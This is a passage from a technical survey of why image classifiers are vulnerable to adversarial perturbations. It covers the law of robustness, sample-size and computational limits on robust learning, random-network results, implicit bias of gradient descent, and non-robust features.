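$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2 .$$

With a large radius, chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's manifold, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises. The distance also depends on the radius, since a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 is much too far for a standard attack to cover, because a perturbation of 8 levels per value has a squared length of at most 3.

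The sampling method creates a more serious problem. The starting noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio already equals the input dimension $D$, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. When estimated from $N$ samples, the ratio is about $D/(1+D/N)$. A million samples would give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10-sized noise and 130,800 for ImageNet-sized noise. The reported values for undefended networks are about 3,060 on CIFAR-10 and over 130,000 on ImageNet, almost exactly what unmodified noise would give.

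If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples keep the dimension of the noise. A high participation ratio then results largely from the samples being close to the noise, so it isn't independent evidence for what causes that closeness. The same applies to the link between dimension and distance from the starting noise. The measurements do show that noise lies very close to every class in an undefended network. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from natural images, and the distances correlated strongly with those from noise.

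Part of the correlation might also disappear if each network had a threshold suited to its usual confidence, instead of a fixed threshold of 0.9. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on test images they classify correctly, so the search has to go further in them to reach 0.9. Dividing all of a network's class scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink its perceptual manifolds, but its predictions, and therefore its robust accuracy, would stay the same.

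The correlation is imperfect, since one network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as an undefended network's. Adversarial training also changes much else besides dimension, which weakens the comparison. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could lower the dimension. Lowering it without training the network on attacks, and then measuring robust accuracy, would test their explanation directly.

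## What robustness costs in network size, data and computation

Adversarial training produces much more robust networks than standard training does, but even the best defended networks misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. One explanation is that robust classifiers exist but need more parameters, more training examples or more computation to learn than classifiers that are only accurate. Theorists have proved versions of this claim for each of these three resources.

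### The law of robustness

How large does a network have to be to fit its training data smoothly? Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output changes with the input. They considered $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1, each with a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss, and a two-layer network with $m$ neurons. They conjectured that any such network that fits all the labels has

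$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{n/m}$$

for some constant $c$, whatever its weights.

A training set the size of CIFAR-10's has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. Ignoring constants, a network can fit the labels with one neuron for every 3,072 images, or about 16 neurons. Under the conjecture, that network's Lipschitz constant is at least 55. If its output at an image is 1, the decision boundary at 0 could be as close as 1/55 of the image vector's length.

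Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with the data would take about 50,000 neurons, one per image. Bubeck and colleagues get a smooth fit with that many by giving each training image $x_i$ its own neuron, which computes $10\max(0,\,x_i\cdot x-0.9)$ and responds only to inputs close to that image. If the conjecture is right, no two-layer network can fit the labels as smoothly with far fewer neurons than this brute-force memorisation uses.

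Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version, which covers deep networks as well. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples of $d$ values each,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, which turns this into the conjectured $\sqrt{n/m}$.

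For the proof, start with a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and ask how likely it is to fit random labels by luck. It would have to be near 1 at about half of the images and near −1 at the others. By concentration of measure, a smooth function takes almost the same value at nearly all inputs, so at least one of these two values is rare, with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of fitting all $n$ images is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most

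$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}.$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

For the 50,000 images, $nd$ is about 154 million, so a smooth fit needs about 150 million parameters. With 1.5 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 10. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a model that stores every training image and places a smooth bump on each one needs only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

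### Which dimension to count

The figure of 150 million comes from counting every pixel value as a separate dimension, although natural images vary in far fewer ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective" dimension, and they compared the law with results from the adversarially trained digit networks of Mądry and colleagues. The robust accuracy of those networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters.

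By the same reasoning they estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. They called the comparison highly speculative, and the estimate depends heavily on the dimension assumed for the data. They cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which with 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. For CIFAR-10, an effective dimension of 20 would reduce the requirement from 150 million parameters to 1 million.

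The factor $d$ also depends on how strongly the data concentrate. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, meaning that the values of any smooth function cluster around their mean as tightly as a bell curve. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, this bound is about 1.004, so it rules out almost nothing.

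*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies an intermediate case, where large deviations from the mean are more common than under a bell curve but still exponentially rare. The original bound then holds only while the number of parameters $p$, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples $n$. For much larger networks, the bound weakens to order $n\sqrt d/p$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so a smooth fit to the 50,000 images might need only $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or about 2.8 million.

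### Shmalo's proof for unlimited weights

The number of parameters doesn't limit how many functions a network can represent if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because a single unbounded weight can encode a very large number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore bounded the weights, and they constructed a three-layer network with unbounded weights that violates the law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) likewise settled the two-layer conjecture only for bounded weights.

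In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removed the limit for every activation function made of straight pieces, including the common ReLU, $\max(0,t)$. With high probability, any such network that fits the random labels has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C\,m\,n\,d)}} .$$

With 50,000 images and 50,000 neurons, the logarithm is about 30 if $C$ is 1, so it weakens the conjectured bound by a factor of about 5.

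A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, which puts a kink in the network's output along that hyperplane. After merging neurons that share a hyperplane, Shmalo writes the network as a linear part plus a sum of terms

$$\alpha_j\max(0,\ u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1. Now pick a point that lies on one hyperplane and on none of the others. Close to that point, every other neuron is linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope by exactly $\alpha_j$. The slope always stays between $-L$ and $L$, so $\alpha_j$ can't exceed $2L$ in size. (For inputs on a sphere, the bound has an extra factor that depends on the position of the hyperplane.)

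Suppose that two neurons have coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000. If they share a hyperplane, they cancel. If their hyperplanes are parallel and a tiny distance apart, their slopes cancel everywhere except in the gap, where the slope is 10,000. Huge coefficients in a smooth network must therefore cancel on a shared hyperplane, so Shmalo can count functions as if the weights had been bounded from the start.

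The conjecture without the logarithm and the case of smooth activations are both still open. With smooth activations, two neurons with almost identical inputs and huge opposite weights can add up to a gentle function. For general activations, Shmalo proves the conjectured rate only for very narrow networks, with at most of order $\log n/\log\log n$ neurons, and within a range of dimensions that shrinks as neurons are added. It is also open whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons than examples can always be as smooth as the law allows. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for a special case with close to the minimum number of neurons, where $n$ is roughly an even power of $d$ and the network fits the labels only approximately.

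### From the worst slope to robust accuracy

The law applies only when a model's error on its training data is lower than the randomness, or noise, in the labels would allow on new data. If the labels had no noise, a small, smooth classifier might fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting "noise" as the difficult part of a task, roughly the error rate of good models. They also note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level would avoid the law's conclusion, and that early stopping helps adversarial training in practice.

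A model with a large Lipschitz constant can still have high robust accuracy, because the constant guarantees only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any natural image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A further problem for classifiers is that multiplying all the class scores by 10 multiplies their Lipschitz constant by 10 but leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged, as *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out.

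Von Berg and colleagues replaced the slope with the average $L_2$ distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, if a classifier fits the training data too closely, this average distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, on a scale where a typical input has length 1. With as many parameters as images, this expression equals 1/55 for CIFAR-10. In their experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network.

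This quantity is much closer to robust accuracy, but it also shows that the law accounts for little of the vulnerability. For the WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million parameters, the limit would allow an average distance of about half an image's length, ignoring constants. The usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5 is less than 2% of an image's length if a typical pixel value is 0.5, yet the undefended network's robust accuracy within that budget is 0%. The law also sets the same limit for this network and its adversarially trained version, so it can't explain the difference between them.

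Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that size alone doesn't make a model smooth. They studied two simplified networks, and measured sensitivity as the slope at a test input times the input's length:

- In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. For a wide class of activations, its sensitivity grows at least like $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons it has.
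- A neural tangent kernel model approximates a network whose weights barely move from their starting values. With an activation that treats $t$ and $-t$ alike, its sensitivity falls as fast as the law permits.

Shmalo saw a similar gap in a small experiment with 192 random points in 24 dimensions. Shmalo trained the networks with a penalty on an upper bound on their Lipschitz constant, to push them towards smooth fits.

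| Neurons | Conjectured minimum, with $c=1$ | Measured Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

The possible smoothness improved fourfold, but the networks hardly became smoother. The penalty was only a proxy for the Lipschitz constant, and Shmalo did not train the networks to the true minimum, so the procedure may have missed smoother fits.

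Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, worst slope and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) began to address it by showing that a smooth model that fits its training data below the noise level has a lower loss under attack on that data than on new data. But for arbitrary data, the paper's bound on the slope is again of order $n^{1/d}$, which is almost uninformative for images.

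### How many examples robust learning needs

A network can also learn to resist attacks on its training images but often fail to resist them on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Under attack, it classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. The network evidently had enough parameters to resist these attacks on the 50,000 training images.

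Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a model in which the arithmetic is simple. Each input is

$$x=y\,\theta+\text{noise},$$

where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers of size about 1. The noise in each value has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions this hides the signal in any single value, but all the values together reveal the class.

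One labelled example $(x,y)$ is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The classifier uses the weights $w=yx$ and labels a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$. The signal contributes about $d$ to this product, and the noise contributes about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which is a small fraction of $d$ if the constant in $\sigma$ is small.

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, so this sum is about $\sigma d$, and the attack overcomes the signal once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Resisting the attack then takes about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, or

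$$n\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs more data by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. When examples are few, the entries of the best estimate of $\theta$ are all small enough to fit within the attacker's budget. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, which removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between the classes. The same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those examples.

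According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the gap to other norms with a tight bound. The extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the same model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters that determine $\theta$ up to its sign, and a single label determines the sign. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites a similar result, in which unlabelled data reduce the number of labels to what ordinary learning needs.

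The gap disappears for some kinds of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and each matches its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough to learn a robust classifier. Images of handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer made digit networks nearly as robust to changes of up to 0.1 as the best networks of the time. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

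Experiments on real images partly agree with the theory. SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, is large enough to show where more data stops helping. Ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The first model also predicts that simple averaging becomes robust with enough data, even without adversarial training. This prediction fits less well, because Stutz and colleagues found that more data did not make networks with standard training more robust. Their largest training set, of 40,000 images, may still have been too small, or standard training may rely on patterns that stay fragile however precisely the network learns them.

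### When robust learning is intractable

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier might take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to determine a robust classifier if one exists, although the search for it may take exponential time. They also constructed a task for which a simple linear classifier is easy to learn and accurate on unmodified inputs. A classifier that withstands large perturbations exists for this task, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn one that withstands even small perturbations.

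A statistical query algorithm can query the data only for averages, which it receives with a small error. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since it follows a loss averaged over many examples. The result is a theorem about this type of algorithm and needs no unproved assumption about computation, but a different type might succeed.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a second construction, which covers all efficient algorithms but relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudo-random generator stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's task, a robust classifier can tolerate perturbations about as large as the inputs, but learning the task is computationally hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification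 and Win-Win Results* (2019) adds further tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn.

Some older hardness results lost their basis in October 2026, when OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow describes this in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The statistical query result does not depend on the hypothesis. Cryptographic assumptions usually require only that no algorithm succeeds in polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. For example, an algorithm that takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would need $2^{100}$ steps at $n=10{,}000$. The refutation therefore doesn't by itself undermine constructions that rest on such assumptions, though it would matter for any that needed fully exponential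 hardness.

Natural images probably do not resemble these tasks. People recognise attacked photographs without effort, so a robust classifier exists and is fast to use, although evolution may account for much of the learning. Adversarial training with ordinary gradient descent also achieves over 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for the constructed tasks.

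Computational hardness could still account for part of the remaining gap. We would expect a network to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones if it had too little data or if the task were computationally hard to learn, because memorising the training set is easy in both cases. More data would help only in the first case, and on SVHN robust accuracy kept rising with more images after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving.

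## What random weights and gradient descent produce

Why does standard training end up with fragile weights when adversarial training can find much more robust ones for the same architecture? Training might create the vulnerability, or the vulnerability might already be present in the random initial weights and survive training.

### Networks before training

Theorists usually study random networks with a single output $f(x)$, whose sign determines which of two classes the network predicts. Because these networks are untrained, their predictions are correct only by chance, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the predicted class.

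The simplest example is a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $d$ random weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$. If the input values are about 1 in size, the input has length about $\sqrt d$. The output is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. The gradient is $w$, which also has length about 1, so moving the input a distance of about 1 along $w$ or $-w$ is enough to change the output's sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is about 2% of the input's length, close to the usual $L_2$ budget for real images.

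Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that many deep random networks are easy to fool. For any fixed input $x$ of dimension $d$, moving a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ along the gradient, up to logarithmic factors, almost always changes the network's classification. Unlike the theorems based on concentration of measure in the data, this one holds for any data, including data that some other classifier could label robustly. Its main restriction is that each layer must be much narrower than the one before.

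Later papers removed this restriction in stages. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) allowed wide two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, but also showed that a random ReLU network that is deep enough has no adversarial examples, because it gives nearly the same output for every input.

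Both papers excluded networks with exponentially many neurons. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that these networks are vulnerable too. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but Montanari and Wu needed to show this only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves.

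These results all concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional and apply the same weights at every position. Daniely (2025) covered convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, using an argument about rotations. Applying the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position does not change how likely a random network is to give either answer. With a suitable activation function, the network gives each answer on half of the rotated copies of an input. By concentration of measure, nearly every copy is then close to one that gets the opposite answer. The proof shows that an adversarial example exists but gives no way to find it.

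### Why one gradient step is enough

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel proved that for an input $x$ whose values are at most 1 in size, a single gradient step changes a random convolutional network's answer with probability at least 95%. The length of the step does not grow with the number of input values $d$, and if most of the values are not close to zero, it is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. This bound can't be improved in general, because a random linear function already needs a perturbation of that order.

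The proof establishes three facts, each with high probability, for some constants $a$ and $C$:

- The output is small: $|f(x)|\le a$.
- The gradient is large: $\|\nabla f(x)\|\ge C$.
- The gradient is nearly constant: within a distance of $2a/C$ of $x$, it changes by at most $C/3$.

Suppose $a=1$ and $C=0.5$. The gradient then has a length of at least 0.33 everywhere within a distance of 4. Following it for that distance changes the output by at least $4\times0.33=1.33$, enough to take an output of at most 1 past zero. This version of the argument uses many tiny steps, but a slightly more technical one shows that a single step also works.

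The output is small for the same reason as in the linear example. To show that the gradient is large, Daniely and Mehalel bound how much each layer can shrink a signal and combine the bounds across layers. The third fact is harder to prove because a convolution reuses its weights, so the entries of the large matrix that represents it depend on each other. But a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so a Fourier transform splits the matrix into small blocks, and standard results on random matrices apply to these.

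In two-layer networks with smooth activations, the gradient has a length of about 1 but changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ per unit of distance, so it stays nearly constant until the perturbation is almost as long as the input. For random networks, this confirms Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Photographs don't fit the assumptions of the convolutional theorem well. The theorem requires every layer, including the input, to have at least a constant times $\log P$ channels, where $P$ is the number of positions, and the number of channels can't grow much from one layer to the next. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 channels at 1,024 positions ($\log P \approx 7$), and the first layer of an image network typically has many more than 3. The theorem also requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture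 that similar ideas would cover it.

### From random weights to trained ones

These proofs assume a fixed input and weights drawn independently of it. Training makes the weights depend on the data, which undermines all three facts, most clearly the first, because lowering the loss pushes the outputs for training images away from zero. A larger output protects an image only if the gradient doesn't grow in proportion, and the theorems don't establish which grows faster. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

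A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that the distances to adversarial examples remain similar after training. They trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, scaling each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. The random-network theorem predicts distances on that scale, but the agreement doesn't show that the cause is the same in trained and random networks.

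Adversarial training also starts from random weights but produces a much more robust network, so random initialization alone doesn't determine whether a network is robust. Melamed and colleagues showed that some of the initial randomness can remain after standard training when the data lie in a linear subspace. In other cases, training changes all the weights that matter and still produces a fragile network.

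### Margins in weight space

When many sets of weights fit the training data, the training algorithm determines which one we get. Theorists call its tendency to favour certain sets implicit bias. They usually study it for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. For example, doubling every weight and bias in a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by 4 and leaves its predicted classes unchanged.

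Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, making the weights larger lowers the usual losses further. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction matters. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved that this direction tends to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

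where $\theta$ is the list of all weights and biases and $y_i$ is +1 or −1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

Maximising the margin means making the weights as small as possible while keeping every output at least 1 in size. For a linear classifier without a bias, this also maximises robustness, because an input with an output of 1 lies at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple example in which maximising a neural network's margin does not maximise its robustness.

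The training set has $d$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$, where $x_j$ is zero everywhere except in position $j$. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. Each of the two networks below has one neuron per training input, multiplies each neuron's output by that input's label, and adds up the results. Both output exactly the correct label on every training input. The numbers are for $d=3{,}072$.

| | Neuron $j$ computes | Sum of squared weights and biases | Perturbation that changes the class |
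|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | $\max(0,\ 2x_j\cdot x/d-1)$ | 6,148 | at least 27.7 |
| Fragile network | $\max(0,\ x_j\cdot x/d)$ | 3,073 | 2.8 or less |

In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps all but one of the neurons well below their thresholds. The fragile network has no biases, so those neurons are exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can then slightly activate all 1,536 neurons of the opposite class, which together outweigh the one correct neuron. The fragile network is still the better solution to the margin problem because leaving out the biases makes its weights smaller.

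This example does not prove that training finds the fragile network, but a theorem by Vardi and colleagues does for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. Every stationary point of the margin problem is then vulnerable to a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, although a network exists that resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. For random inputs with 3,072 values, however, the near-perpendicular condition typically allows fewer than ten training examples.

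In experiments, the effect went well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels (more than 30,000 for $d=1{,}000$). At least 92% of the points ended up on or very near the margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the answer for all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. By Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly, but these experiments suggest that training may not find a smooth fit even when the network is large enough to have one.

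### Clustered data

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only training inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new inputs by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters. Each cluster has one of two labels and a centre of length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly perpendicular. Each input is a centre plus noise. If the training set is large enough to include every cluster, and gradient flow first fits the training data, it then finds a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly.

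Suppose the data form 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length 100, half the clusters in each class and almost no noise. A network can classify these data robustly with one neuron per cluster that responds only to inputs near that cluster's centre. Frei and colleagues use neurons of the form $\max(0,\ 4\mu_j\cdot x/d-2)$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre and $d$ is the number of dimensions. At a centre, exactly one neuron is active, with an output of 2 and a slope of $4/\sqrt d=0.04$, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 50.

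Now compare a linear classifier that adds up all the centres, with a plus or minus sign according to their class:

$$w=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\mu_j .$$

It also classifies every centre correctly, with an output of +1 or −1. But its slope is $\sqrt{k/d}=0.1$, so a perturbation of length 10 brings the output to zero. The perturbation changes the input by only 1% of a centre's length along each of the 100 directions, but these changes add up to cancel the output. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels instead of clusters.

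Frei and colleagues proved that a trained ReLU network, although it isn't linear, is also sensitive to all $k$ directions. An attacker can fool it with a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, whereas the hand-built robust network resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and the class of the input, so it works on nearly all inputs and on every network gradient flow might reach. With little noise, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same data would be about as robust as the hand-built network, so the vulnerability isn't inherent in the data.

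### Feature averaging and finer labels

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses what individual neurons learn in two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights, trained on clusters whose centres are exactly perpendicular. It proves that gradient descent makes each neuron's weights approach a nearly equal average of cluster centres, instead of giving each cluster its own neuron. Min and Vidal had conjectured this in 2024. The proof covers a finite number of gradient descent steps, so it doesn't rely on infinitely long training.

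Averaging is a natural result of coarse labels. Suppose a network has to separate animals from vehicles. A neuron that responds equally to cats, dogs and horses helps classify all three, and the labels never require the network to tell them apart. Li and colleagues proved that a network that learns to identify the individual clusters develops separate neurons for them. Combining its answers into the original two classes produces a classifier with the best possible order of robustness, $\sqrt d$, without any training on attacked inputs. In their experiments on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness.

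For real images, the labels would have to be finer than class names. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds, and the undefended network trained on it still has 0% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may combine many small, meaningful features into one fragile feature, which finer class labels would not necessarily prevent. They also cite experiments in which labelling the parts of objects made classifiers substantially more robust.

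Changing the activation function can also help. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if the neurons use a polynomial ReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power. The example of 100 clusters above shows why this might work. If each cluster has its own neuron, changes of 1% along each of 100 directions can add up to 100%, but squaring reduces each contribution to 0.01%, for a total of 1%. The fragility therefore comes from combining gradient flow with ordinary ReLU neurons, not from gradient flow alone.

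### How slowly the margin improves

Even when the implicit bias favours a robust network, gradient descent may take too long to reach it, as in the two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues. It has two training inputs on a line, $x=-1$ with label −1 and $x=1$ with label +1, and the network

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2).$$

The best boundary is at 0, at a distance of 1 from both inputs, and gradient flow converges to it. After the early steps, the boundary lies at

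$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

During training, the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as $\ln t$ after $t$ steps, because the loss on each input and its gradient shrink exponentially as the output grows. The boundary therefore approaches 0 as $1/\ln t$.

Suppose that the biases start at zero, the weights start at 2.8 and −0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The paper's update rules then give approximately these results:

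| Steps | Boundary | Distance to the nearer input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 400 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| $6\times10^{56}$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The boundary starts in the best place because the biases are zero. Training pushes it away and then brings it back extremely slowly. The example is not a rare accident. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them learned to classify both inputs. By their formula, the constant in the numerator is at least 1 in about 10% of such successful runs. (Here it is 1.3.)

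Slow convergence alone does not explain adversarial examples. In this example the distance never falls below about 79% of the best possible, whereas the perturbations that fool image networks are around 2% of the image's length or less. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they did not measure how far those networks remain from their best margin.

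The slow rate also weakens the results of Vardi and Frei and their colleagues, because their theorems describe the limit of gradient flow. If networks approach that limit only logarithmically, practical training may stop long before the theorems apply. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the step size until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary training. The finite-time proof of Li and colleagues avoids this problem, but only for networks that start with small weights.

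### From clusters to photographs

For clustered data, the theory predicts adversarial perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, this is $1/\sqrt k$ of the input's length, so the data would need about 2,500 clusters for a perturbation of 2% of that length to fool a network. Photographs might well have that many, given the variety of objects, poses and backgrounds.

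The theorem of Frei and colleagues does not cover that many clusters at realistic input sizes. With $d = 3{,}072$ input values, perpendicular centres and noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ per value, its conditions allow at most 9 clusters. The predicted perturbation would be about a third of the input's length. If the noise is as long as the centres, the conditions allow no clusters at all. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including when no linear classifier can separate the data.

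Real image classification also differs from the model in ways that adding more clusters wouldn't fix. Photographs of different classes share backgrounds, colours and textures, so their clusters are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular. The networks that classify them also have many layers instead of two. The model's universal perturbation is a weighted sum of the cluster centres. For photographs, this would look like a faint blend of typical images, whereas the perturbations that usually fool deep networks look like noise.

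## Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that an adversarial perturbation consists of real evidence for the wrong class. Most of the explanations so far treat the perturbation as foreign to the task, for example as a step off the data manifold or a weakness left over from training. In this paper's account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. Standard training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change to the image.

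### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

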